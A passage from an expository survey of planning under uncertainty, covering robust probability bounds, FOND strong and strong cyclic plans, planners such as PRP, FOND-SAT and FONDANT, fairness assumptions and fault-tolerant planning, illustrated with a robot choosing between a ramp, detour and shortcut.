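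Such bounds can get stuck when an agent can cycle between states without penalty. In an example from the same paper, the agent can leave a pair of states and collect a reward of 1, or stay there without penalty. If the upper estimate for both states starts at 5, it remains 5 forever, because staying appears to keep a value of 5 available. Meggendorfer and colleagues fix this by merging the states of such a cycle into one and deleting the moves that only lead round it. The agent can then only leave, and the upper estimate drops to 1.

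The merging is safe only if the environment cannot change which outcomes are possible. The method therefore assumes constant support, meaning that every distribution in an uncertainty set gives positive probability to the same outcomes, and only the sizes of the probabilities are uncertain. Without some such assumption, the environment may have no best move. Suppose the environment chooses a number p, after which the process moves to state A with probability p, to state B with probability p², and otherwise stays put and tries again with the same p. For positive p, the process ends in A with probability p / (p + p²) = 1/(1 + p). This probability approaches 1 as p shrinks toward 0, but at p = 0 the process never leaves, so the probability of reaching A is 0. An environment that prefers A therefore has no best choice, because any positive p can be improved on by a smaller one.

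If the support is constant and the sets include their boundaries, both players have best strategies that use neither memory nor randomness. Interval sets always avoid the missing-optimum problem, because the environment needs only their corners. For SSPs, Meggendorfer and colleagues also give a version with error bounds that does not require constant support. For some other aims, such as the long-run average cost, they may have to go through the possible supports one by one, though they conjecture a better way exists.

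He and Parker extend the approach to several agents acting simultaneously. If two agents have directly opposed aims, the opponent can also be given the environment's choices, so the game still has two players. In their tests, solving it took about as long as solving the same game with exact probabilities. If the agents' aims differ without being opposed, the environment becomes a third player that tries to lower their combined payoff. A stable arrangement, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy, may then fail to exist even though each exact version of the game has one, because strategies that are stable for one set of probabilities need not be stable for another. He and Parker require every possible transition to have a lower bound above zero, which ensures constant support, meaning that the same transitions are possible under every allowed set of probabilities. The robot's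 ramp, with p in [0.1, 0.9], meets this requirement, but a ramp that might be impassable does not.

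## How is a plan found without any probabilities?

Robust planners compare actions by weighing the costs of their outcomes. A planner that has only a list of outcomes can't do this, but it can still find the states from which an agent can be sure of reaching the goal. The basic methods do this by growing or shrinking sets of states until the sets stop changing. Practical planners look for the same plans without listing every state.

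### An action as a precondition and a list of effects

Modellers usually describe a state by the facts that hold in it rather than list every state. *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) defines a FOND problem by a finite set of atoms (statements that can be true or false), the atoms true at the start, the atoms the goal requires, and a set of actions. A state is the set of atoms that are true at a given moment.

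An action a has a precondition pre(a), the atoms that must be true before the agent can take it, and a list of alternative effects, exactly one of which happens. Each effect e has a set add(e) of atoms that it makes true and a set del(e) of atoms that it makes false. If e happens in state s, the next state is

s[e] = (s \ del(e)) ∪ add(e),

which removes the atoms in del(e) from s and then puts in those in add(e). The set F(a, s) of possible next states contains s[e] for every effect e on the list.

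The robot's problem needs only three atoms, at-S, at-G and at-D.

| Action | Precondition | One effect | Alternative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | at-S | add at-G, delete at-S | no change |
| Detour | at-S | add at-G, delete at-S | none |
| Shortcut | at-S | add at-G, delete at-S | add at-D, delete at-S |
| Wait | at-D | no change | none |

This notation is short even when the number of states is enormous. With n atoms there are up to 2ⁿ states, so 30 atoms allow more than a billion.

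### Growing a set backwards from the goal

To find a strong plan, the planner builds up the set T of states from which the agent can reach the goal whatever the outcomes. T₀ contains only the goal states. In each round the planner adds every state that has an action whose outcomes all lie in the set found so far:

Tᵢ₊₁ = Tᵢ ∪ { s : F(a, s) ⊆ Tᵢ for some action a available in s }.

It stops when a round adds nothing. Bertsekas's condition for the shortest-path calculation without probabilities relies on the same test.

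For the robot, T₀ = {G}, and the first round adds S because of the detour. Neither the ramp nor the shortcut could have added S, since the ramp may leave the robot in S and the shortcut may end in D. No action ever adds D, so the final set is {G, S} and the plan is the detour. Without the detour, the set would stay {G} and the robot would have no strong plan.

Once S is in the set, both outcomes of the ramp are in it too, so a planner that checked only the final set might wrongly assign the ramp to S. Nebel and Mattmüller (2013), in *Principles of AI Planning*, avoid this by requiring that the action for a state added in round i lead only to states from earlier rounds. Each step then brings the agent at least one round closer to the goal, so an agent starting in that state reaches the goal within i steps.

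The method also finds a strong plan whenever one exists. If a state is outside the final set, each of its actions has at least one outcome that is also outside, so bad luck can keep the agent outside forever, whatever it does.

### Shrinking a set until every state can still reach the goal

The ramp needs a different computation, because a plan that may return to the same state can't be built in rounds that only move forward. The planner starts with all states as candidates and removes those that fail a test. Nebel and Mattmüller (2014) call this procedure "prune".

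1. Let C be the set of all states.
2. Start a new set W with the goal states. Add a state to W if it has an action with at least one outcome in W and all its outcomes in C. Continue until W stops growing.
3. If W equals C, stop. Otherwise make W the new C and return to step 2.

In the robot's first round, C is {S, G, D}. S joins W because each of its three actions can lead to G and none can lead outside C. D does not join, so C shrinks to {S, G}. In the second round, the shortcut no longer qualifies because it can lead to D, which is now outside C. The ramp still qualifies because its two possible outcomes are G, which is in W, and S, which is in C. The detour also still qualifies. W is again {S, G}, and the procedure ends with the ramp and the detour accepted and the shortcut rejected.

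Removing one state can make it necessary to remove another. Suppose a robot starts in a yard, Y, and has to reach a goal, G. There is also a bridge, B, over a river, D, and a platform, P, on a hill. The robot cannot escape from the river.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Y | Road | B |
| Y | Hill | P, Y |
| P | Slide | G, B |
| P | Steps | G, Y |
| B | Cross | G, D |
| D | Wait | D |

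Here the pruning takes two rounds, and a third confirms the result.

| Round | Candidates | Order in which states join W | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y, P, B, D, G | G, then P and B, then Y | D |
| 2 | Y, P, B, G | G, then P, then Y | B |
| 3 | Y, P, G | G, then P, then Y | none |

The first round keeps the bridge because crossing it can succeed and the river is still a candidate. Once the river is removed, the only action on the bridge risks reaching a removed state, so the bridge is removed too. This rules out the road and the slide, which can lead to the bridge. A planner that stopped after the first round could have sent the robot to the bridge.

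To extract a plan, the planner numbers the remaining states by the order in which they joined W in the last round, with G as 0, P as 1 and Y as 2. For each state, it picks an action that stays among the remaining states and has at least one outcome with a lower number. The resulting plan takes the hill at Y and the steps at P. The robot may slip back to Y many times, but it always has a path to G. The graph has no strong plan because every action that can reach G has another possible outcome, so the backward computation adds nothing in its first round.

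The pruning never removes a state from which a strong cyclic plan exists. All the states such a plan can visit start as candidates. The plan's actions never lead outside these states, and each of them has a path to the goal, so they all join W in every round. Traverso, Daniele and Vardi proved in 1999 that their algorithm returns a strong cyclic plan if one exists and otherwise reports failure. Whether a robot that keeps trying will reach the goal depends on whether the outcomes are fair, which the next section covers.

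### Storing sets of states as formulas

Both computations may have to examine every state in every round. Nebel and Mattmüller put the limit for programs that list states explicitly at about 10⁸ or 10⁹ states, and a problem with 30 atoms already reaches that limit.

MBP, the planner that Cimatti and colleagues built on model-checking techniques, stores a set of states as a logical formula instead of listing the states. The formula "at-S" stands for every state in which the robot is at S. If the model also had 20 lamps that could each be on or off, the same formula would stand for more than a million states. MBP keeps its formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that test one atom after another and share identical parts.

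The planner can also carry out the backward step on formulas. It writes each action as a formula that links the atoms before the action to copies of the same atoms after it. A state joins the set if the action can be taken there and all its outcomes are in the set. The planner finds all such states at once with logical operations on the formulas, without listing them. In an example from Nebel and Mattmüller, the agent can take an action only when atom a is false. One effect makes a true, and the other makes a true and b false. Working backwards from "a is true" gives "a is false".

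The formulas can still become very large. According to *Safe-Planner* (Mokhtari, Sathya and colleagues, 2021), MBP also searches a very large state space in most problems because it has no estimate of the distance to the goal to guide it.

### Assuming good luck and then repairing the plan

Classical planners, which assume that every action has exactly one outcome, are fast and well developed. Several FOND planners use them by first splitting each action into one action per possible outcome. The ramp becomes "ramp that succeeds" and "ramp that slides back", and the classical planner can use either. The result is a weak plan, because it works only if each action turns out as the plan assumes.

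The planner PRP, introduced in *Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2012), then goes through the outcomes that the weak plan left out. If one of them leads to a state with no action yet, PRP calls the classical planner again from that state. It repeats this until every state that the plan can reach has an action.

For the robot, the classical planner might first return the shortcut with its good outcome, since one step is the shortest possible plan. The shortcut's other outcome is D, from which no plan exists, so PRP records the shortcut at S as a forbidden state-action pair, discards its plan and starts again. This time the classical planner might return the ramp with its good outcome. The ramp's other outcome is S, which already has an action, so the plan is complete. If the classical planner had returned the detour instead, PRP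 would have had nothing to repair.

PRP also works out which facts each action needs, using a backward calculation called regression. Starting from the goal, it removes the atoms that an action's chosen effect supplies and adds the action's precondition. The result is a partial state, and the action applies in every state that matches it. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (Geffner and Geffner, 2018) illustrates how much this can reduce the number of states a plan must handle. In its example, a car drives along a road with a spare tyre at each place, and it may or may not use each spare. Any combination of spares may remain behind the car, so the number of reachable states doubles with every place added to the road. But spares behind the car no longer matter, so a road with m stretches needs only 2m partial states. For 20 stretches, that is 40 partial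 states, compared with more than half a million combinations of leftover spares.

PRP generalises failures in the same way. In triangle tireworld, a standard test problem, a car must drive from one corner of a triangular road network to another. Any move may cause a flat tyre, and only some places have a spare. The direct route is short but risky, while the longer route through the third corner always has a spare. When PRP finds that the car is stuck with a flat tyre at a place with no spare, it drops the irrelevant facts about spares elsewhere. It then forbids the move to that place from every neighbouring place, wherever the other spares are.

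When an outcome is unexpected, PRP first looks for a short way back to the expected partial state. After a flat tyre, this usually means fitting the spare and carrying on. Muise and colleagues found that such local repairs help when they are very short but slow the planner down in some larger problems, so PRP limits the effort it spends on them.

*PRP Rebooted* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2023) describes PRP's successor, PR2, which keeps one graph of partial states and their actions and another of the full states that the search has reached. Once PR2 has shown that the plan from a partial state is strong cyclic, it stops exploring the full states that match that partial state. PR2 also gives the classical planner a distance estimate that accounts for the other possible outcomes, which improved PR2's performance more than any other change.

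The weakness of this approach is that a classical planner looks for short plans that can succeed by luck, and there may be very many of them. Geffner and Geffner call a weak plan misleading if it is shorter than the shortest successful run of any plan that solves the problem. In one of their test problems, an agent must get from one island to another. It can swim and risk drowning, or take a longer route over a bridge after moving any animals that block it. A classical planner can produce many plans in which the agent needlessly moves a few animals and then swims. A replanner may have to reject a great many of these before it tries the bridge.

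Safe-Planner, from Mokhtari and colleagues, reduces this problem by giving the classical planner only one outcome per action at a time and trying different combinations. In the combination where the shortcut leads to D and the ramp slides back, the classical planner can find only the detour. But this can also rule out good plans. In one of their examples, the goal is to make both x and y true, and the only action makes one or the other true. Repeating the action works, but the classical planner can never reach the goal with only one of the outcomes. Safe-Planner therefore keeps the version with all the outcomes as a last resort.

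Another remedy is to consider every outcome during the search. The planner in *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (Pereira, Pereira and colleagues, 2022) searches forwards to a limited depth and assigns an action to a state only after it has solved every state that action can lead to. If it finds no plan, it raises the limit and searches again.

### Encoding the whole plan as one formula

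FOND-SAT, Geffner and Geffner's planner, writes the search for a plan as a single logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula. The formula describes a controller, a small graph of at most k nodes with an action at each node and an arrow for each effect. One node is the start and another is the goal.

Some variables record which atoms must be true at each node, which action the agent takes there and which node follows each effect. Two others, ReachI(n) and ReachG(n, j), stand for "node n can be reached from the start" and "the goal can be reached from n in at most j steps". The central condition is that ReachI(n) implies ReachG(n, k), so the goal must be reachable in at most k steps from every node the agent may reach.

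The formulas for strong and strong cyclic plans differ in one line. For a strong cyclic plan, ReachG(n, j + 1) holds if ReachG(n′, j) holds for **some** successor n′ of n, while for a strong plan, ReachG(n′, j) must hold for **every** successor n′.

For the robot, k = 2 is enough, with one node for S and one for G. The ramp has one arrow to G and one back to S. It satisfies the strong cyclic version because G is one step away, but it fails the strong version because S would have to be closer to the goal than itself. The shortcut fails both because a node for D could never have a path to G.

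FOND-SAT starts with k = 2 and raises it by 1 until the solver finds a solution. Because the solver handles all the branches of a plan together, misleading plans cause it much less trouble, but it has difficulty when a plan needs more than about 30 nodes.

### Keeping only the smallest states

FONDANT, which Aminof and colleagues presented in September 2026, uses the backward computation for strong plans but stores far fewer states. In their formulation, preconditions and goals only require atoms to be true. An extra true atom therefore never does harm, because every available action stays available and each effect leads to a state with at least the same atoms as before. If the agent can guarantee reaching the goal from some state, it can also do so from any state that contains the same atoms and more. The planner therefore needs to keep only the minimal states, those from which no atom can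 be dropped without losing that guarantee. These states form an antichain, a collection in which no member contains another.

The backward step builds new minimal states directly. For an action a with effects e₁ to e_K, FONDANT picks a known minimal state bₖ for each effect, none of whose atoms that effect deletes, and computes

x = pre(a) ∪ (b₁ \ add(e₁)) ∪ … ∪ (b_K \ add(e_K)).

The set x contains what the action needs, plus everything that its effects will not supply. FONDANT starts with the minimal state {at-G}. The detour adds at-G itself, so x = {at-S}. The ramp and the shortcut each have an effect that does not add at-G, so x would require the robot to be at G already, and FONDANT skips both actions. If the model contained the 20 lamps, {at-S} would still cover every combination of them.

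For each minimal state x, FONDANT stores an instruction ⟨x, a, r⟩, where a is the action and the rank r is the round in which x was found. In a state s, the agent follows the lowest-ranked instruction whose x is contained in s. Suppose the robot could leave S by a long route, or through a gate if it had a pass. The instruction for {at-S, has-pass} would have a lower rank than the one for {at-S}. A robot with a pass matches both instructions, so it takes the gate. Whatever the action's outcome, the next state matches an instruction of lower rank, so an agent that starts at rank r reaches the goal within r steps.

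FONDANT also discards candidates containing atoms that can never be true together, such as at-S and at-G. If it runs out of candidates before it covers the starting state, no strong plan exists. In its designers' tests, it solved all 213 benchmark problems that have a strong plan. A second run, which needs only one good outcome per action, finds weak plans. FONDANT then combines the two kinds into best-effort plans, which a later section covers.

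### Staying out of failure states for ever

Some tasks have no end point. A driverless car should never hit a wall, however long it drives. In Schmalz and Jain (2026), *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, which appeared in March, the model has a set of failure states in place of a goal, and a plan is safe if no possible run ever enters one. A state is safe if a safe plan exists from it. Schmalz and Jain write this as a value that is 1 in every failure state and elsewhere satisfies

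V(s) = min over a of max over s′ in F(a, s) of V(s′).

The calculation starts with a value of 0 in every other state, and a state is safe if its value stays 0. This is the robust Bellman equation without step costs, and with an environment that picks the outcome directly. Loops now help the agent, because a run that circles forever among safe states never fails.

A planner can solve the equation by working backwards from the failure states, marking actions and states as unsafe. An action is unsafe if any of its outcomes is unsafe, and a state is unsafe if all its actions are. If D is the robot's only failure state, the shortcut is unsafe, but S is safe because the ramp and the detour are safe. The ramp would be safe even if p were 0, since sliding back to S forever never leads to D. In the yard example, the river makes the bridge unsafe, which rules out the road and the slide, just as in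 the pruning. But if the robot could also wait in the yard, waiting forever would be a safe plan that never reaches G.

Nebel and Mattmüller call this aim maintenance and illustrate it with an animal that has to keep crossing a desert between a river and a pasture. Its thirst grows when it is away from the river, its hunger grows when it is away from the pasture, and it dies if either exceeds 2. No state completes the task, so the plan cycles from the river through the desert to the pasture and back the same way.

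Spreading unsafety backwards takes time proportional to the number of transitions, but it failed on Schmalz and Jain's test problems, which had too many failure states to list. BDDs did not help because they grew too large after a few backward steps. An earlier method, TarjanSafe, searches forwards and often finds a safe plan quickly, but it can re-explore the same states along every path. In one family of problems with 2d + 2 states, it has to follow 2^d paths.

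Schmalz and Jain's own method, iPI, also searches forwards. It tries one action in each state and follows all the outcomes. When an outcome is unsafe, it switches to another action, and when a state has no actions left, it marks the state as permanently unsafe. It may have to repeat the whole pass, because a state that it accepted early may lead to one that it marked later. It stops when a pass meets no unsafe state or when the starting state turns out to be unsafe. Every unsuccessful pass marks at least one new state, so the number of passes can't exceed the number of states. iPI is intended for testing policies that neural networks have learned. If the policy's action in a safe state can lead to an unsafe one, the tester has found a fault.

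A planner for ordinary FOND problems can also handle this aim after a small change to the model. The modeller adds an artificial goal as an extra possible outcome of every action outside the failure states, and turns each failure state into a trap from which the goal can't be reached. A strong cyclic plan for the new problem must therefore avoid the traps. Conversely, any plan that avoids the traps is strong cyclic, because each of its actions could lead to the artificial goal.

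### No estimate of time or cost

The strong cyclic computation accepts both the ramp and the detour and gives no reason to prefer either. The number it assigns to each state counts only the steps the agent needs if every outcome is favourable.

In the yard example, Y has the number 2. If the hill succeeds with probability h and the steps with probability t, the expected number of actions from Y is (1 + h)/(ht). The robot needs 6 actions on average when both probabilities are 0.5, and 110 when both are 0.1. The plan and the number 2 are the same in both cases.

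A strong plan limits the number of steps but not the cost, since the basic FOND model has no costs. Adding them would make little difference on the available benchmarks for comparing FOND planners, because, as Pereira and colleagues note, every action in them has a cost of 1.

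## When does trying again and again reach the goal?

The strong cyclic computation accepts the ramp because the robot can still reach G from every state the plan leads to. But every attempt could fail. To guarantee that the robot arrives, we need a further assumption about the outcomes, called fairness.

### What fairness rules out

A run is fair if, whenever the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome of that action in that state also occurs infinitely often. The only run on the ramp that never reaches G is the one in which the robot slides back every time. That run is unfair because the robot tries the ramp at S infinitely often and never climbs it, so every fair run ends at G.

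Rodriguez and colleagues prove that a plan is strong cyclic exactly when all its fair runs reach the goal. With finitely many states, an endless run must return to some state infinitely often, and if the run is fair, it also visits every state the plan can lead to from there. Under a strong cyclic plan, the goal is one of those states, so a fair run reaches it. A plan that is not strong cyclic can lead to a state from which it cannot reach the goal, so some fair run fails. A strong plan reaches the goal even on unfair runs.

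The words "in the same state" are essential. Suppose the robot climbs from S to a ledge and then from the ledge to G, and falls back to S if it fails on the ledge. In one possible run, it always succeeds at S and always fails on the ledge. The action "climb" then succeeds infinitely often and fails infinitely often, yet the robot never reaches G. This run would be fair if the definition counted outcomes for each action without regard to the state. D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018), in *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis*, point out that a naive definition fails because it doesn't make the outcomes of different actions independent. Earlier work had mostly left fairness informal and defined strong cyclic plans by their structure. D'Ippolito and colleagues wrote the fairness assumption in temporal logic, a formal language for statements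 about what happens over time, and proved that strong cyclic plans are the right solutions under it.

*Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal $\mu$-Calculus Formulae* (2024) describes several strengths of fairness used in program verification. Weak fairness requires an action to occur eventually if it is always available. Strong fairness requires it to occur infinitely often if it is available infinitely often, even with interruptions. A program waiting for a printer that alternates between free and busy gets its turn under strong fairness but may wait forever under weak fairness. The planners' assumption resembles strong fairness applied to an action's outcomes.

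Fairness concerns only infinite runs, so no finite record can rule it out. A robot that has slid back a million times may still be on a fair run. We therefore cannot use fairness to predict how many attempts the robot will need.

### How many attempts the ramp takes

A planner needs probabilities to estimate how many attempts the robot will need. Under stochastic fairness, every listed outcome has a fixed probability above zero, but the planner may not know it. If each attempt at the ramp succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the number of attempts needed depends heavily on p.

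| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for 90% confidence | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 459 | 688 |

For small p, 99% confidence takes roughly 4.6/p attempts.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) shows how this affects a robot with a limited budget. The paper proves that a rover using its planning method will end its mission with probability 1, even when actions fail, provided the planner always finds a plan if one exists. At the measured rate of success, all 1,000 trials reached the goal, after a median of 4 planning episodes. When the researchers halved that rate, the median rose to 16 episodes, and 9 of the 1,000 trials ran out of their budget of 80 actions. These 9 trials don't contradict the proof, because it assumes no budget.

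### Success that is possible at every attempt but never certain

Stochastic fairness also assumes that the probabilities don't dwindle. Suppose each slide polishes the ramp, so that the chance of success is 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on. The chance that every attempt so far has failed is then

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × …

which is 0.5 after one attempt, 0.375 after two, 0.328 after three and 0.308 after four. It never falls below about 0.289. The robot therefore fails forever with probability 0.29, although it could have succeeded at every single attempt. After ten failures, its chance of ever succeeding is less than one in a thousand.

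Every attempt has the same possible outcomes, {G, S}, so a FOND planner that models the ramp as before accepts the plan. Its fairness assumption excludes an endless run of failures, but on this ramp that run happens 29% of the time.

The robot can still reach G with probability 1 if its chance of success falls more slowly. Suppose the chance is 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. The chance that n attempts all fail is then 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero. But the robot needs 99 attempts for a 99% chance of reaching G, and the expected number of attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

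A modeller who doesn't know how fast the probability of success might fall needs a fixed positive lower bound on it for every attempt. If that bound is l, the chance that n attempts all fail is at most (1 − l)ⁿ and the expected number of attempts is at most 1/l, even if the probability changes between attempts. The original ramp has a lower bound of 0.1.

### Goals that involve more than reaching a state

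The same plans count as solutions for reaching a goal state whether fairness is defined as a rule about runs or as stochastic fairness. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2020) shows that the two definitions differ when the goal concerns the order of events.

Their example has three places in a row, which they call l, m and r, for left, middle and right. The agent starts at l and has only one action. From either end, the action leads to m, and from m it leads to l or r. The goal is to be at l and, two steps later, to be at l again. Consider the run

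l, m, r, m, l, m, r, m, …

The agent leaves m for l infinitely often and for r infinitely often, so the run satisfies the fairness rule. But the agent always goes to r after arriving from l, so it never returns to l in two steps, and the plan fails under the rule. If the outcome at m is instead random with fixed probabilities, the agent has the same positive chance of turning back each time it arrives from l, so it eventually does with probability 1.

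The rule requires only that each single outcome keep occurring. Stochastic fairness is stronger, because any finite sequence of outcomes that remains possible infinitely often eventually occurs with probability 1. A plan that succeeds under the rule therefore succeeds with probability 1 under stochastic fairness, but some plans that do so can fail under the rule.

Aminof and colleagues found that three published papers had overlooked this difference. The papers' algorithms extend the state with a memory of how much of the goal the agent has achieved, then look for a plan that is fair in the enlarged problem. In the example, this splits m into "m after l" and "m after r". The agent always leaves "m after l" for r, so the run above is unfair in the enlarged problem, although it was fair in the original one, and the algorithms ignore it. They can therefore accept plans that fail under the intended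 fairness rule. They are correct if the outcomes are random.

When there are infinitely many states, the two kinds of fairness can disagree even about reaching a place. In an example from *Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems* (2026), a position on a line changes at each step by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.5. A run in which every step is −0.1 moves away from the target forever, but it is still fair because no region stays within reach long enough for the rule to apply. The average step is +0.2, so random runs tend to drift the other way.

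### An environment that can always choose failure

Fairness is a poor assumption when an opponent controls the outcome. The opponent can make the robot slide back down the ramp every time, so only the detour is safe.

Camacho and McIlraith note that pressing a lift's call button again and again will eventually open the doors, but playing the same lottery number forever does not guarantee a win. They also show that assuming fairness can lead to an absurd plan. Block A sits on block B, and the goal is to have A on the table. The gripper sometimes drops a block onto the table when it tries to pick it up. One strong cyclic plan repeatedly picks A up and puts it back on B until the gripper drops it. This plan reaches the goal only through a fault, so it would never finish with a reliable gripper. A better plan puts A on the table once the gripper holds it, and works whether or not the gripper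 drops the block.

An environment can be unhelpful in places without reacting to the agent, which puts it between chance and an opponent. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) defines such an environment for games in which the agent relies on certain events recurring, such as a door opening. Some events may stop, but which ones recur can't depend on the agent's strategy, provided the strategy leaves all of them possible. For any fixed strategy, the waits between recurrences must also be bounded. These conditions prevent the environment from closing a door whenever the agent approaches. The agent doesn't know which events will recur, so it estimates this from what it observes and switches between prepared strategies. With probability 1, it settles on the right one.

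### Marking some actions as fair and others as adversarial

Many problems contain both kinds of action. Suppose the detour and the shortcut are closed, and S has a gate whose guard may open it or leave it shut. The ramp's outcomes are random, but the guard may keep the gate shut forever.

A strong planner finds no solution, because both the ramp and the gate can leave the robot at S. A strong cyclic planner accepts both and may return a plan that has the robot wait at the gate, although only the ramp is right.

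Dual FOND planning, which Geffner and Geffner introduced, gives this answer by labelling each uncertain action as fair or adversarial. The planner assigns each state a number, with 0 for the goal. If the plan uses a fair action in a state, at least one outcome must have a lower number than that state. If it uses an adversarial action, every outcome must have a lower number. With 0 for G and 1 for S, the ramp passes because G has a lower number than S. The gate fails because one of its outcomes is S, which can't have a lower number than itself. FOND-SAT needs only a small change to its formulas to apply this rule. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)* (2020) describes a robot that plans with several models of the world at once. Its planner uses an adversarial version of walking that includes every outcome allowed by any of the models.

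An action may be fair only under certain conditions, which fixed labels cannot express. The FOND+ model of Rodriguez and colleagues states these conditions as assumptions of the form A/B, where A and B are sets of actions. An action in A counts as fair on a run only if the agent takes the actions in B finitely often on that run. (Camacho and McIlraith had earlier used the name FOND+ for a different model, which labels individual outcomes.) FOND+ planning is the same as strong planning when there are no assumptions, and the same as strong cyclic planning when A contains every uncertain action and B is empty.

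Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate the effect with a problem that has only one possible plan. Action a leads from the start to one of two intermediate states. In either one, the agent takes action b, which leads to the goal or back to the start.

| Assumption | Does the plan reach the goal? |
|---|---|
| Neither action is fair | No |
| Only a is fair | No |
| Only b is fair | Yes |
| b is fair, and a is fair if b stops | Yes |
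| a is fair, and b is fair if a stops | No |
| Each is fair if the other stops | No |

Only b can reach the goal, so the plan works exactly when b is fair. In the last two rows, b is fair only if the agent eventually stops taking a. An endless run must return to the start again and again, and the agent takes a each time, so this condition never holds and b may lead back to the start forever.

### Quantities that rise and fall by unknown amounts

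Conditions of this kind arise when an action changes a quantity by an unknown amount. Suppose a cleaning robot has to remove all the dirt from a floor. Each cleaning removes some of the dirt and adds to the load in the robot's bin, which must be empty before the robot can clean. Each trip to the rubbish container removes some of the load. The robot can tell whether any dirt is left on the floor or in the bin, but not how much.

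*Qualitative Numerical Planning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2019) studies such problems, which Srivastava and colleagues introduced in 2011. The planner turns them into FOND problems in which each decrease either brings the quantity to zero or leaves it positive. Ordinary fairness would then guarantee that repeated decreases eventually reach zero, even if the quantity increases in between, which is too strong a guarantee. If the robot spilled dirt from the bin onto the floor on every trip, it could clean up one handful and spill another forever. A strong cyclic planner would still accept this plan, because each round of cleaning might be the last.

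The right condition is that a quantity must reach zero if the agent keeps decreasing it and increases it only finitely often. Bonet and Geffner also require each decrease to be at least some fixed amount ε > 0, unless it brings the quantity to zero. Otherwise the robot could remove half the remaining dirt each time and never finish. The bound ε serves the same purpose as the lower bound on p for the ramp. FOND+ expresses this with one assumption A/B for each quantity, where A contains the actions that decrease it and B contains those that increase it.

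A procedure called SIEVE tests whether a plan satisfies this condition. It builds a graph of the plan's states and possible transitions, then removes each transition whose action decreases some quantity, provided that no path back to the state where the transition began increases that quantity. It repeats this until it can remove no more, and accepts the plan if no loops remain.

In the version without spills, the robot empties the bin whenever the bin holds dirt and cleans when the bin is empty. Nothing adds dirt to the floor, so SIEVE removes the cleaning transitions. Then nothing in the remaining graph adds to the bin, so it removes the emptying transitions too. No loop remains, and the plan is sound. With spills, each action increases the quantity that the other decreases, so SIEVE can't remove either and rejects the plan.

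The robot's plan reaches the goal in finitely many steps, but nobody can state a limit in advance, because each round of cleaning may add any amount to the bin. The same plan works for any initial amount of dirt, and researchers use such problems to find one policy for a whole family of tasks. Bonet and Geffner, for example, describe a policy that clears a given block however many blocks are stacked on it. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) builds a version of the termination test into learning, so the learned policies can't loop forever.

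### Assuming a limited number of failures

Planners can also avoid assuming fairness by assuming a limit on the number of faults instead. Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, observe that uncertainty in practice often comes from rare errors in otherwise predictable actions. They give each action one normal outcome and a set of faulty ones, and call a plan n-fault tolerant if it reaches the goal whenever at most n faults occur. Their example is a two-engined aircraft, which can recover from the failure of one engine but perhaps not of both.

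To find such a plan, they add a fault counter to the state. A faulty outcome raises the counter by 1, and once the counter reaches the limit, only normal outcomes remain possible. An ordinary strong planner can solve the resulting problem.

For the ramp with at most k failures, the states at the bottom are (S, 0), (S, 1), ..., (S, k). Each slide moves the robot to the next of these states, and from (S, k) the ramp can lead only to G. The plan no longer visits any state twice, so it is a strong plan with at most k + 1 attempts. Its worst-case cost is k + 1, which is less than the detour's 4 if k is at most 2.

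This guarantee covers at most k failures. More than k failures occur with probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁺¹, so k = 6 is enough for 99% confidence if p = 0.5. If p = 0.1, the robot fails more than 6 times with probability 48%, and 99% confidence requires k = 43. These limits allow the 7 and 44 attempts calculated earlier.

Counting faults can also lead a planner to accept a risky plan. With k = 1, a valid plan is to try the ramp and, if it fails, take the shortcut, because after one fault the model rules out a fall into D. Domshlak (2013), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, proves that if every action has at least one normal outcome, a solvable problem has a plan that ignores the count. The proof replaces an action chosen after more faults with the one chosen in the same state after fewer. Here it replaces the shortcut with the ramp, and the result is a strong cyclic plan.

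Domshlak also shows how the limit changes a plan. A robot has to drive to a destination over roads that may cause a flat tyre, and it can collect one spare at each of two places. If it plans for no faults, it drives straight there. If it plans for one, it picks up the spare on its route, and if it plans for two, it first makes a detour to collect both.

Counting failures still allows the robot to retry an action that has failed. This makes sense if each attempt is independent, but not if the action failed because a road is closed. In *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues therefore assume that an action that has failed can't be used again. With only the ramp and the detour available, the robot could then still reach the goal after one failure, by taking the detour when the ramp fails, but not after two.

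The limit on the number of faults need not be exact if the agent can replan. In *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty*, Pineda combines planning for a bounded number of faults with continual replanning. In tests on two problems, this method performed near-optimally even when the number of faults exceeded the bound.

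## When do the two approaches accept the same plans?

Both kinds of planner can start from the same list of outcomes for each action. A FOND planner either assumes that the outcomes are fair and accepts strong cyclic plans, or assumes nothing about them and accepts only strong plans. A robust planner also has an interval for each outcome's probability. If the agent must reach the goal with probability 1 under every allowed distribution, the plans a robust planner accepts depend on which outcomes can have probability zero.

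### Every listed outcome has a lower bound above zero

If every listed outcome of every action has a probability of at least e, where e is above zero, the plans that reach the goal almost surely under every allowed model are exactly the strong cyclic plans.

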